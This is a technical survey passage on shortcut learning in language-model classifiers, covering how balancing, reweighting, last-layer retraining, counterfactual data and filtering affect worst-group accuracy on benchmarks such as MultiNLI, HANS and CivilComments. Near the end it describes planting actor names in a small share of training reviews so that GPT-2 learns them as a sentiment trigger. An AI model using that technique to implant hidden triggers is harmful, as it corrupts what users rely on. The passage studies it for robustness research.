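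In a simple example, a single feature separates two classes with bell-shaped distributions, centered at −5 and 5, each with a standard deviation of 1. The boundary falls halfway between the rightmost example of the left class and the leftmost example of the right class. If the left class has 10,000 examples, its rightmost one will on average lie about 3.85 from the class's center, at −1.15. If the right class has 100, its leftmost one will on average lie about 2.51 from its center, at 2.49. The boundary is then at 0.67, too close to the small class. Discarding 9,900 examples from the large class brings it back to 0 on average. When the classes are equal in size but the groups within them are not, the imbalance between groups tilts the boundary, and the classifier relies partly on the shortcut.

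All of this depends on the tails of the data, that is, how often extreme values occur. If a feature is spread evenly between two fixed limits, a large group and a small group will both have examples close to the limits, and further examples barely move the extremes. Chaudhuri and colleagues proved that training without subsampling then approaches the best boundary. Even with long tails, their result for groups requires the groups to differ enough in size that their extremes differ by more than the distance the shortcut puts between the groups' centers.

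Their evidence that real data meet these conditions is limited, and none of it comes from text. They plotted the main features that a network had learned on Waterbirds and CelebA and found that the distributions had tails. Retraining the network's last layer on a balanced subsample raised worst-group accuracy from 63% to 88% on Waterbirds and from 36% to 83% on CelebA. The gains were nearly as large when they reduced the network's 2,048 features to four, which makes it very hard for the last layer to memorize thousands of images. But a classifier with four features may be unable to separate the data, in which case ordinary imbalance, rather than tails, could explain the gains.

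### When worst-group accuracy falls during finetuning

On CivilComments, balanced training can fail long before 100 epochs. LaBonte and colleagues finetuned BERT on it for 20 epochs with standard settings and no early stopping, balancing the classes by upsampling, upweighting or subsetting (their name for subsampling). With upsampling and upweighting, worst-group accuracy collapsed during training until it was no better than without balancing. They believe the model overfits the smaller group within the smaller class. Non-toxic comments outnumber toxic ones by almost eight to one, so upsampling repeats each toxic comment about eight times as often as a non-toxic one.

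Stopping early or tuning carefully can prevent much of the damage, which may be why reweighting performed about as well as subsampling in the comparison by Idrissi and colleagues. A developer who uses standard settings and trains to the end may see a much larger difference between the two methods.

Hill and colleagues balanced the groups rather than the classes and found a similar collapse on CivilComments with both upsampling and upweighting. On MultiNLI, only upweighting caused a collapse. The simplest version of the theory doesn't explain this. LaBonte and colleagues found that BERT never fits all of MultiNLI's training data, so the weights should keep their influence. That influence may be harmful. Hill and colleagues suggest that upweighting gives too much importance to noisy examples in the small groups.

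Subsetting avoids this repetition but does harm when the larger class contains a small group. In Waterbirds, it cuts the 184 training images of landbirds over water to about 56. In CelebA, the smallest group, blond men, belongs to the smaller class, so subsetting keeps all of its images and increases their share of the training data.

The balancing method also affects whether larger models do better on the worst group. LaBonte and colleagues compared five sizes of BERT, from 4 million to 109 million parameters, along with image models of various sizes. With a suitable method, larger models generally had higher worst-group accuracy, by up to 12 points among models that fit all their training data and up to 40 points among models that didn't. With no balancing or an unsuitable method, worst-group accuracy stayed flat or fell as size increased, and the harm was most severe on CivilComments.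 Average accuracy rose with size in every case, even when worst-group accuracy didn't. On MultiNLI, where the classes are already equal in size, larger models did much better on the worst group.

These results qualify the warning by Sagawa and colleagues about large models. Sagawa and colleagues trained either small networks or linear classifiers on fixed features, whereas LaBonte and colleagues finetuned whole pretrained models. A pretrained model may already represent the core feature well, in which case using that feature would require less memorization. The models tested were still far smaller than current language models.

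### Retraining only the last layer

Last-layer retraining can avoid the problem because it lets developers balance the data after most of the training is over. They reset the finetuned model's last layer and retrain it on held-out data, keeping the other layers frozen. One version, deep feature reweighting, uses held-out data with groups of equal size.

The method assumes that ordinary training has taught the network both the core feature and the shortcut, and that the last layer relies too much on the shortcut. Held-out data are useful because the network hasn't memorized them. A conflicting example that it gets wrong still has a high loss, so balancing can still affect how the last layer is retrained. Developers also need group labels only for the held-out examples.

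LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023) compared several versions in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*. The table shows BERT's worst-group accuracy. The early-stopping figures come from earlier work by other researchers, so differences in training may explain part of the contrast.

| Method | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Whole model, classes balanced by sampling | 61.4% | 69.2% |
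| Whole model, classes balanced by sampling, early stopping | 78.9% | 68.0% |
| Last layer retrained, classes balanced | 80.4% | 64.7% |
| Last layer retrained, groups balanced | 81.8% | 70.8% |

On CivilComments, retraining the last layer with balanced classes improved on the whole model's result by 19 points, and balancing the groups added little more. As with other class balancing on this data set, the gain may have little to do with the identity shortcut. On MultiNLI, class-balanced retraining lowered accuracy by more than four points. Group-balanced retraining beat training the whole model by 1.6 points, about as much as results varied between runs.

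The 19-point gain was puzzling because the held-out data had the same group imbalance as the training data. LaBonte and colleagues called it a "free lunch" because it required no extra data or labels. In December 2025, Hill and colleagues, including two of the same researchers, tested an explanation based on maximum margins. They supposed that ordinary training squeezes the features of each class toward an average dominated by the large groups, which biases the last layer. The features of held-out examples would not be squeezed, so retraining the last layer on them could bring it closer to a fairer maximum-margin boundary.

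The evidence went against both parts of this idea. The features did not collapse onto their class averages, even after more than three times the usual number of training steps. The retrained last layer was still far from the maximum-margin solution after ten times the usual number. A group's margin on the held-out data was also only weakly related to its test accuracy. On CivilComments, the correlations ranged from −0.14 to 0.06.

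Hill and colleagues concluded that the balance of the held-out data matters most, which is consistent with their experiment on group sizes. Retraining helped on CivilComments largely because it repaired the damage that upsampling had already done to the baseline model. When they used no class balancing at either stage, retraining did no better than ordinary training on any of the four benchmarks. Their findings also suggest caution about the limit in the linear example, because real training runs, even of a single linear layer, may end long before they reach it.

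### Predicting when balance will matter

In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) propose checking how differently the pretrained model represents the groups, to predict whether balancing them will make any difference before a developer collects or discards data. If the model represents examples with the same label in nearly the same way whether or not they have some attribute, then training on one kind should prepare it for the other.

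They measure the difference by total variation distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. Suppose that for each label the distance between the two groups' representations is at most ε. Now train two last layers on the same frozen model, using data sets that differ only in their mix of groups. Alloula and colleagues proved that

difference in accuracy on a group ≤ 2ε + difference in overall accuracy.

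If ε is 0.03 and the overall accuracies are equal, changing the mix can shift a group's accuracy by at most six percentage points. When the distance is large, the theorem doesn't guarantee a small shift, but it doesn't imply that balance will matter either, so that part of the hypothesis rests on experiments.

The researchers varied a group's share of the finetuning data from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points, keeping the total fixed. They did this for many attributes in four data sets: handwritten digits, chest X-rays, skin images and CivilComments. In the digit task, which was to tell odd digits from even ones, the model represented red and green digits similarly but separated high digits from low ones. Its accuracy on red digits barely depended on how many were in the finetuning data, while its accuracy on high digits dropped sharply when they were missing. In the real data sets too, accuracy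 tended to depend more on the mix when the model separated the groups more. The correlations ranged from 0.33 to 0.93 when the researchers finetuned whole models or trained them from scratch.

Three more familiar predictors did not work consistently: how rare a group was in the original training data, how badly the model did on it, and how unequal its labels were. This may help explain why giving more weight to small or difficult groups has uneven results.

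However, the effects were often small, and Alloula and colleagues warn that the distance is hard to estimate for small groups and tends to be overestimated. Their experiments also changed how common an attribute was, not how strongly it predicted the label. For a shortcut such as word overlap, the main problem is its correlation with the label. Overlap can still predict the label in a data set with equal numbers of high-overlap and low-overlap pairs, as it does in the invented one.

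## Does it help to add counterexamples or filter out easy examples?

Weighting and subsampling can only use the conflicting examples that a data set already has, and there may be very few. Developers can also add conflicting examples (which many papers call counterexamples) or filter out examples that are too easy for a model.

### How much a few conflicting examples matter

In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) asked why pretrained models do better on HANS than models without pretraining. They trained each model on MNLI for 20 epochs, several times longer than usual.

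| Model | Ordinary MNLI | HANS, both halves |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base without pretraining | 67.9% | 49.9% |
| BERT-base | 84.5% | 62.5% |
| BERT-large | 86.2% | 71.4% |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.4% | 74.1% |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.1% | 77.1% |

They then sorted MNLI's non-entailment pairs by word overlap and removed those with the most overlap. After they removed 6.4% of the training data, most of the pretrained models did no better than guessing on HANS. Removing the same number of random pairs did no harm. Pretraining had helped the models learn from the rare training pairs in which overlap gives the wrong answer, rather than teaching them to rely less on word overlap in general.

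How rare these pairs are depends on the definition. Tu and colleagues counted 727 non-entailment pairs in which the premise contains every word of the hypothesis, while McCoy and colleagues counted 261, probably because they matched words differently. But the removed 6.4% of MNLI is about 25,000 pairs, so most of them had only partial overlap. The models probably learned from the partially overlapping pairs too.

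An experiment on paraphrases measured the effect of far fewer counterexamples. The training set, QQP, has 364,000 pairs of questions from the website Quora, and the task is to decide whether the two questions in a pair mean the same thing. Pairs made of the same words usually do. The challenge set PAWS breaks this rule with pairs such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and the same question with "smart" and "dumb" swapped. BERT trained on QQP scored 36.1% on PAWS, and 45.9% when Tu and colleagues trained it on related data sets at the same time. Most of that gain disappeared when they removed 228 pairs that break this rule, less than 0.1% of QQP. The score fell to 38.2%, whereas removing 228 random pairs left it at 44.3%.

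An accuracy of 45.9% is still poor, so a few hundred examples are not always enough. When the researchers finetuned models directly on part of each challenge set, accuracy on HANS quickly reached 100%. On PAWS, whose sentences are longer and more complex, the models struggled to reach 90% even with almost 12,000 examples.

Rare examples also take longer to learn. BERT's accuracy on ordinary MNLI data leveled off after about three epochs, but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. A developer who stops when ordinary accuracy stops improving may stop too early. (On CivilComments, where LaBonte and colleagues repeated the rarer class many times, long finetuning did harm instead.)

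### Counterexamples written by a program

If a few hundred pairs can matter this much, a developer might write more of them. Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) did this in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* with a program that swaps the subject and object of a sentence. It turns "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" into "16 El Grecos contain this small collection". The two sentences form a new training pair labeled "neutral".

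The researchers added 101, 405 or 1,215 such pairs to MNLI and finetuned BERT. They also tried a mixed set of 405 pairs that included passive sentences. Some of the passive pairs were entailments, such as a sentence and its passive form.

| Added pairs | Lexical overlap, entailment | Lexical overlap, non-entailment | Subsequence, non-entailment | Constituent, non-entailment | All of HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
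| None | 96% | 28% | 5% | 13% | 57% |
| 101 swaps | 93% | 46% | 9% | 17% | 60% |
| 405 swaps | 77% | 71% | 25% | 23% | 63% |
| 1,215 swaps | 77% | 73% | 23% | 18% | 62% |
| 405 swaps and passives | 92% | 64% | 13% | 26% | 65% |

Accuracy on ordinary MNLI data stayed at 84% throughout. With 405 swaps, about 0.1% of the training data, the shortcut gap on lexical overlap shrank from 68 points to 6, but part of that reduction came from a 19-point drop in accuracy on the entailment pairs. Every added swap combines high overlap with a non-entailment label, so the model may have learned to predict non-entailment too often when overlap is high. The results for the mixed set, which had examples of both labels, support this explanation. Entailment accuracy fell by only four points, and the overall score on HANS was the best of any set.

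Accuracy also improved on sentences that the program had not written. With 1,215 swaps, it rose from 33% to 83% on non-entailment pairs with relative clauses, such as "The actors called the banker who the tourists saw" paired with "The banker called the tourists". Min and colleagues think this supports McCoy and colleagues' view that BERT had much of the grammar it needed but did not learn from MNLI how to apply it. Shuffling the words at random and assigning random labels did not help, so the added pairs had to contain grammatical information.

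Passives were an exception, with BERT's accuracy rising only from 1% to 13% on pairs such as "The senators were helped by the managers" and "The senators helped the managers". The researchers suspect that pretraining had not given BERT the knowledge it needed. The subsequence and constituent results also remained far below chance. Someone must also know the shortcut and find a transformation that breaks it before a program can write counterexamples.

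### Counterexamples written by people

A person can edit an example without knowing which shortcuts it contains. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019), workers on Mechanical Turk edited texts just enough to flip the label. One worker made a negative film review positive by changing the "worst" scene to the "wildest" and 3 stars to 8. The original and edited texts form a counterfactual pair, which is two nearly identical texts with different labels.

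If a worker edits a negative review of a horror film to make it positive but keeps the word "horror", that word appears equally often with each label in the pair. So does every other word the worker keeps. Counterfactual pairs can therefore balance many features at once without group labels or a list of shortcuts.

Kaushik and colleagues collected edits to about 2,400 film reviews and 2,500 pairs from SNLI, an older inference data set similar to MNLI. For each SNLI pair, workers edited the premise twice, once to produce each of the other two labels, and then did the same with the hypothesis. The project cost $10,778. The table compares BERT models finetuned on equal amounts of data within each task (3,400 reviews or 8,300 sentence pairs).

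| Test data | Original examples only | Original and edited examples |
|---|---|---|
| Original film reviews | 90.2% | 88.5% |
| Edited film reviews | 86.1% | 95.1% |
| Amazon reviews | 80.0% | 85.1% |
| Twitter posts | 79.3% | 82.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 85.3% | 89.4% |
| Original SNLI pairs | 77.8% | 73.5% |
| Edited SNLI pairs | 55.4% | 67.1% |

The gains on edited examples are weak evidence because workers produced those examples in the same way as the edited training data. The gains on Amazon, Twitter and Yelp are more convincing, but they concern only sentiment. For inference, Kaushik and colleagues did not test their models on HANS or any other outside data set.

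*Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) reports that adding edited pairs to a small training set improved generalization to other inference data, but adding a similar number of ordinary pairs worked just as well. The edited pairs sometimes made models less robust on challenge examples. If editing a pair takes a worker as long as writing a new one, as the paper assumes, there is no clear reason to pay for edits as training data. Edited examples are still useful as test data, according to the paper.

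Joshi and He's explanation, in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021), is that workers make only a few kinds of change, which limits what a model can learn from the pairs and can even strengthen other shortcuts. In the word lists that Kaushik and colleagues published, "no" is among the ten words that workers inserted most often when they edited a hypothesis to turn an entailment into a contradiction, but not among the ten they removed most often when editing in the opposite direction. The edits may therefore have strengthened the link between negation and contradiction, a shortcut already in the data.

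One response is to make the edits more varied. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) used a language model to make larger changes to reviews while keeping them similar to the originals. Training on these texts improved sentiment classification on both familiar and new kinds of text, and in some settings it worked better than training on human edits.

*AutoCAD* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) extended automatic editing to inference. The system masks the words that most affect a trained classifier's prediction. A second model fills the gaps to fit a different label, and the system keeps the result only if the classifier predicts that label. On new kinds of data, the method did about as well as human edits or better. But the classifier both chooses the words to change and checks the results, and it may itself rely on shortcuts. Its choices matched those of human annotators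 only moderately, with an F1 score of 0.46 (1 would be a perfect match).

### Generating whole data sets

Language models can also write examples from scratch, but they tend to copy the shortcuts in their training data. Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, finetuned GPT-2, a 2019 model, to write inference pairs. When they trained it on SNLI, their filter for shortcuts rejected about 85% of the pairs it wrote. Adding such data unfiltered would have made the shortcuts stronger.

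Their filter starts from a list of features that should not predict the label, including single words, two-word phrases, sentence length and word overlap. For each feature and label it calculates

z = (p − 1/3) / √((1/3)(2/3)/n),

where n is the number of examples with the feature and p is the share of them with that label. With three labels, p should be about one third. If 400 of 900 examples with a certain word are contradictions, z is about 7.1, which is very unlikely to be chance. If 4 of 9 are, the share is the same but z is only 0.7.

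The filter builds the new data set in batches. Before each batch, it finds the features with the highest z for each label in the data accepted so far, then rejects any new example that pairs one of those features with its label. Wu and colleagues also trained the generator further to avoid such pairs, so that less of its output would be rejected. The final data sets were nearly twice the size of MNLI.

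| Training data for BERT | Ordinary MNLI | HANS, both halves |
|---|---|---|
| Original MNLI | 84.1% | 54.4% |
| Original MNLI plus filtered new pairs | 85.1% | 62.6% |
| Filtered MNLI plus filtered new pairs | 83.4% | 67.7% |

Adding the new data to all of MNLI improved both scores. Filtering MNLI as well gave a larger gain on HANS but slightly lowered ordinary accuracy. The paper does not report scores for the two halves of HANS separately, so the size of the remaining gap between them is unknown. Since the halves are equal in size, gains on one must have outweighed any losses on the other. The baseline was also low. Tu and colleagues reached 62.5% on HANS with the same kind of model and unaltered MNLI data, apparently just by finetuning for longer. The benefit was smaller for stronger models, with the new data raising RoBERTa-large from 75.7% to 78.7%.

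### Shortcuts based on concepts

A list of words can miss a shortcut that people express in many ways. In Yelp reviews that mention food, positive labels are more common than negative ones. A model can learn to treat any mention of food as a positive sign, including "Thai steak", even if that phrase never appears in training. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models*, had ChatGPT mark which reviews mention concepts such as food, music or style. They then measured each model's bias. With two labels, the measure is

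(accuracy on positive texts with the concept − accuracy on positive texts without it) − (accuracy on negative texts with the concept − accuracy on negative texts without it).

It is zero if the concept has the same effect on accuracy for both labels. If all four groups count equally, it is twice the shortcut gap.

The researchers compared three remedies on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Downsampling (another name for subsampling) balances the labels among texts that mention the concept. Masking hides the ten words most closely associated with the concept. The third remedy adds new texts with the rarer label, which ChatGPT creates by inserting a mention of the concept into reviews that lack one, without changing the sentiment. For example, it added a sentence about a small café with limited choices to a negative review of a zoo.

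ChatGPT here changes the shortcut and leaves the core feature alone, whereas Kaushik and colleagues had workers change the core feature and leave possible shortcuts alone. Either kind of edit can turn an aligned example into a conflicting one.

Across eight concepts, downsampling reduced the average size of the bias from 4.90% to 3.43%, and adding generated texts reduced it to 2.74%. Downsampling lowered accuracy on texts with the concept for four of the concepts, though gains elsewhere offset these losses on average. Adding generated texts raised average accuracy on texts with the concept from 79.24% to 80.38%. Masking was less effective against bias than either method, which suggests that the shortcut did not depend on just a few words.

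The results behind these averages vary widely. Generated texts cut the bias for music in film reviews from 12.1% to 4.1%, but for style in shoe reviews only from 11.6% to 9.2%. The bias for color in shoe reviews, which was small to begin with, rose slightly. Zhou, Xu and colleagues also had to choose the concepts in advance.

### Filtering out easy examples

AFLite needs no list of shortcuts or concepts. It removes examples that a simple classifier can label too easily, on the assumption that many of them are easy because of shortcuts. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, give the algorithm, shown here with their main settings for SNLI:

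1. Finetune RoBERTa-large on a random 10% of the data, then set those examples aside. Use the finetuned model to turn each remaining example into a list of numbers that represents it.
2. Pick 50,000 of the remaining examples at random, train a linear classifier on their representations, and have it predict the labels of all the others. Do this 64 times with different random picks.
3. Give each example a predictability score, the share of these predictions that were correct. An example that the classifiers labeled correctly in 45 of 50 attempts scores 0.9.
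4. Remove the 10,000 examples with the highest scores, but none that score below 0.75.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with the examples that are left. Stop when fewer than 10,000 examples reach 0.75 or when the data set has shrunk to a chosen size.

Repeating the process matters because removing some examples changes how easy the others are to predict. To test the effect on shortcuts, Le Bras and colleagues stopped filtering when 182,000 examples, a third of SNLI, remained. They finetuned RoBERTa-large on these and compared it with models finetuned on all of SNLI and on a random third. The table shows accuracy on the non-entailment half of HANS, averaged over five runs.

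| Training data | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 550,000 examples | 88% | 28% | 22% |
| Random 182,000 | 57% | 20% | 14% |
| Filtered 182,000 | 94% | 46% | 39% |

Discarding examples at random made the model worse, while filtering made it better than a model trained on three times as much data. But the constituent result varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 15 points. The paper also gives no scores for the entailment half, so part of the gain could come from the model predicting non-entailment more often in general. On other tests, the benefits were smaller and less consistent. For example, the model trained on filtered data was worse at working out who did what to whom than the one trained on all of SNLI.

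A stricter filter left 92,000 training examples. When Le Bras and colleagues filtered the test data as well, RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 92.6% to 62.6%. This drop mainly reflects harder test questions, so it doesn't measure how much filtering lowers accuracy on ordinary data. Human accuracy also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%. AFLite evidently removes some examples that are easy for legitimate reasons, along with ones that are easy because of a shortcut.

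### When hard examples are the wrong ones to keep

Developers also select small subsets of data simply to make training cheaper. Many selection methods favor difficult examples, which are more likely to conflict with a shortcut. In *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) used ten data sets to test whether favoring difficult examples makes models more robust. One of their difficulty scores, EL2N, measures how far a model's predicted probabilities are from the correct label. The table shows worst-group accuracy after training on 40% of the data. The researchers balanced the classes in every subset as far as the data allowed.

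| Selected examples | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 58.2% | 60.5% | 77.4% |
| Random, with groups balanced | 83.3% | 57.6% | 72.0% |
| Hardest | 74.6% | 46.0% | 63.0% |
| Middle difficulty | 50.5% | 61.8% | 63.9% |
| Easiest | 30.2% | 46.0% | 43.2% |

Choosing the hardest examples generally weakened the correlation between the shortcut and the label. Compared with random selection, this raised worst-group accuracy by 16 points on Waterbirds but lowered it by more than 14 points on both text data sets. Balancing the groups did not help on the text data sets either.

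One reason is that some examples are hard because they are mislabeled or too unusual to be informative. Dharmasiri and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds and a data set of car images, using small subsets with equal proportions of each group. Choosing the hardest examples from each group gave worst-group accuracy similar to or lower than choosing at random, even though the shortcut was equally weak in both subsets. Leaving out the hardest 3% of examples restored accuracy for some of the smallest subsets, but no selection rule worked in every case.

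These results don't directly contradict those for AFLite, which also favors hard examples. AFLite scores difficulty differently and recalculates the scores after each round. Its tests on HANS also concerned word overlap, while the shortcut in MultiNLI here was negation. Dharmasiri and colleagues suggest selecting hard examples only if the subset is large enough that a model trained on it matches the accuracy of one trained on a random subset of the same size. A developer can check this without group labels.

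## Can every shortcut be balanced out of a dataset, and should it be?

Most forms of balancing deal with one shortcut or a short list of them. But a training set contains thousands of different words, and many appear more often with one label than with the others. Balancing all of them may be impossible, and some of the associations may be worth keeping.

### A standard for every word

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, propose that in a data set meant to test language understanding, no single word should predict the label. For every word and every label,

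p(label | word) = 1/(number of labels).

With three labels, each label should make up a third of the examples that contain any given word, such as "cat" or "not". Gardner and colleagues count any departure from this standard as spurious, even the link between "amazing" and positive film reviews. A competent reader knows that "amazing" can appear in a negative review, for example after "not" or in sarcasm, and works out the sentiment from how the words combine. Gardner and colleagues accept that the link is useful to someone who only wants to sort reviews accurately.

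To find words that break the standard, they use a z-score, which measures how strong the evidence is that a word leans toward a label. Wu and colleagues later built this score into their filter. *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models* (Serrano, Dodge and Smith, 2023) reports an extreme case: in SNLI's training data, 2,368 examples with the word "nobody" are contradictions and 13 are not. Contradictions therefore make up 99.5% of these examples, compared with an expected third, which gives a z-score of about 68.

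Gardner and colleagues tested all 28,000 words in SNLI with a threshold of about z = 5, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at 1%. A word that appears in 100 examples crosses this threshold if 57% of them share a label, while a word that appears in 100,000 examples needs only 34.1%. The test therefore flags many common words that are only slightly correlated with a label, and it flags more of them as a dataset grows.

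Collecting more data in the same way doesn't remove correlations between words and labels. Suppose people start with equal numbers of positive and negative examples containing "amazing" but reject a fraction r of the negative ones. The positive share of the remaining examples is 1/(2 − r), which is 67% if r is 0.5. A larger dataset would have the same expected share, with less random variation around it.

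Words with high z-scores affect models' predictions. Gardner and colleagues gave one-word inputs to a version of ALBERT, a compact variant of BERT, finetuned on SNLI. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z-scores and the 50 with the lowest. The high-scoring words raised the label's predicted probability by 8 to 15 percentage points more than the low-scoring words did. But one-word inputs are unnatural, and a model may treat the same word differently in a full sentence.

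Their analysis also helps explain why human edits don't always balance a dataset. They proved, under strong simplifying assumptions, that editing removes the leanings if about half the edits change the label. Edits to BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, came close to that proportion, and almost all the detectable leanings disappeared from the edited questions. In a set of edited film reviews, every edit changed the label, and the leanings were about as strong as in the originals.

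### Balanced words, unbalanced pairs

A data set can meet this standard and still contain shortcuts, as Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, demonstrate with four training texts:

| Text | Sentiment |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Each word appears once with each label, so no single word predicts the sentiment. A model can learn what the words mean and how "not" reverses them, but it can also memorize the four pairs. A model that memorizes them will label "not very good" positive, because the text contains "very good", and will have to guess the label when "good" appears alone. Preventing this would require balancing word pairs too, and the same argument then applies to longer combinations.

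But balancing pairs can remove the task itself. Schwartz and Stanovsky's other example is the XOR function, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1:

| Inputs | Output | Output of the example added to balance the pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 1 | 0 | 1 |

The original four examples are balanced for single inputs, and a model can learn the function from the pairs. After the additions, every pair appears once with each output, so a model can no longer learn the function. In general, balancing every combination of words up to the length of the longest text removes all information about the label.

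The word pair is a shortcut in the sentiment example and the core feature in the XOR example. Distinguishing the two cases requires knowing how the task works, because counting how often pairs and labels occur together isn't enough. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate amount of balancing would remove every shortcut and still leave enough to learn. Their argument rules out balancing everything, but they agree that balancing a particular feature that developers have good reason to distrust can improve generalization.

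Schwartz and Stanovsky also describe an arms race in which developers filter out examples that current models solve easily, as AFLite does, and larger models then solve the remaining ones. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the best accuracy rose from 47% to 93% within about two years. They suspect that the larger models find subtler shortcuts. The scores alone can't confirm this, since better understanding would raise them too.

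### Reweighting thousands of words at once

Serrano and colleagues tried to balance almost every common word in four data sets. They included words that appear at least 100 times. The data sets were SNLI, MNLI, QQP, which contains pairs of questions, and QNLI, in which a model decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. They adjusted the weights of all the training examples together so that, among the examples containing any given word, each label would have the same total weight.

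The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between the label shares for a word or a pair of neighboring words and the overall label shares, before and after reweighting. Serrano and colleagues checked 200 random word pairs in each of the three data sets where reweighting had worked.

| Data set | Words included | Imbalance of words | Imbalance of word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 3,866 | 5.7 → 4.0 | 5.9 → 12.2 |
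| MNLI | 6,854 | 2.2 → 8.4 | – |
| QNLI | 3,770 | 4.2 → 1.2 | 13.4 → 17.3 |
| QQP | 4,386 | 15.4 → 4.7 | 21.5 → 22.4 |

Reweighting made MNLI less balanced, perhaps because its words were already close to balanced. Equal weights would have kept the imbalance at 2.2 points, so the failure is partly due to the procedure, which minimized a different measure of error. The result doesn't prove that no better weights exist. In the other three datasets, the words became more balanced but the word pairs became less balanced. One likely reason is that balancing a word can require very large weights on a few unusual examples, and the word pairs in those examples then become strongly associated with the examples' labels.

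Serrano and colleagues then tested whether models trained on the reweighted data were still biased. For each label, they chose the 50 words most strongly associated with it, leaving out very common words such as "the". They sorted the test examples containing these words into "usual" examples, which have the label associated with the word, and "unusual" examples, which have a different one. An example with several of the words can belong to both sets. A model without the bias should be about equally accurate on the two sets. Their permutation test randomly shuffles the model's right and wrong answers and calculates how often the usual set would contain at least as many right answers as it actually did. A small probability (the p-value) is evidence of bias.

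They finetuned RoBERTa-large three times on each version of the data. They also trained one LSTM, an older type of network, on each version without pretraining, to see whether the bias came from the pretraining data.

| Data set | RoBERTa-large, original data | RoBERTa-large, reweighted data | LSTM, original data | LSTM, reweighted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 2 × 10⁻³⁵ to 2 × 10⁻²³ | 1 × 10⁻¹⁴ to 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 6 × 10⁻⁸³ | 2 × 10⁻⁷⁵ |
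| QNLI | 0.006 to 0.05 | 0.26 to 0.76 | 3 × 10⁻⁶¹ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| QQP | 2 × 10⁻²⁶ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 8 × 10⁻²⁰ to 1 × 10⁻⁵ | about 10⁻⁶³⁸ | about 10⁻⁷⁶² |

On SNLI and QQP, the evidence of bias remained very strong after reweighting. On QNLI, the finetuned models had no detectable bias after reweighting, though the evidence of it had been fairly weak before. All the LSTMs were biased, so pretraining data can't be the only source of the bias.

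A p-value measures the strength of the evidence for a gap, not its size. If a model got 91% of 10,000 usual examples right and 89% of 10,000 unusual ones, that two-point gap would have a p-value of about one in a million. With 50 examples in each set, a ten-point gap (90% against 80%) would have a p-value of about 0.13. The results for SNLI and QQP therefore show that some bias survived, but not whether it was large enough to matter. Because the test examples stayed the same, the higher p-values for RoBERTa suggest that reweighting made the gaps smaller. If the model's overall accuracy barely changed, the gaps on SNLI and QQP shrank by roughly a third.

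Serrano and colleagues suggest several reasons why bias survived. Models may relearn it from the word pairs, although this doesn't fit QNLI well, where pair imbalance grew but the finetuned models had no detectable bias. Reweighting also adds no variety, so the model still sees few different examples of a word with an unusual label. It may also make mistakes in the data count for more. SNLI's premises describe photographs, which rarely reveal somebody's favorite thing, so hypotheses with "favorite" are usually neutral, and those with another label may be mistakes. Finally, the researchers trained for 15 epochs, which may have been long enough for the weights to lose some of their effect.

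They conclude that changing the distribution of existing training data may not be enough to reduce bias in language models. Their results support a narrower claim, because the reweighted words in SNLI were still far from balanced and the finetuned models did improve.

### Shortcuts too rare to balance

Very rare features can become shortcuts too. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) trained GPT-2 on about 25,000 short excerpts from film reviews. They put one actor's name into a few positive reviews and another's into a few negative ones. The table shows the model's accuracy on test reviews when 0.3% of the training reviews, or about 72, contained a planted name.

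| Test reviews | Original name | Name planted in positive reviews | Name planted in negative reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 84% | 97% | 54% |
| Negative | 70% | 33% | 87% |

A misleading name lowered accuracy by 33 points on average. When 1% of the training reviews contained a planted name, GPT-2 misclassified every test review with a misleading name. Even when the association was imperfect, with each name in only 0.1% of the training reviews and 80% of those reviews having the expected label, a misleading name lowered accuracy by four points.

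A name that appears in only 72 reviews is hard to balance. It would probably fall below the 100-occurrence cutoff that Serrano and colleagues used. If all 72 reviews are positive, reweighting can't balance the name because there are no negative reviews to weight more heavily. Serrano and colleagues had to leave out a few words with this problem, including "recess" in SNLI. Developers would first have to notice the name, and could then only delete the reviews, hide the name, or write new negative reviews that use it.

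In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with names in 5% of reviews. They trained only a new output layer on DistilBERT. Accuracy was 76% on the original reviews, 87% with a helpful name and 57% with a misleading one.

They also tested an alternative to balancing called invariant risk minimization. Developers divide the training data into parts, called environments, in which the shortcut is reliable to different degrees. Here the name matched the sentiment every time in one environment and 85% of the time in the other. Training then minimizes

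Σ_e [R_e + λ(dR_e/dw)²],

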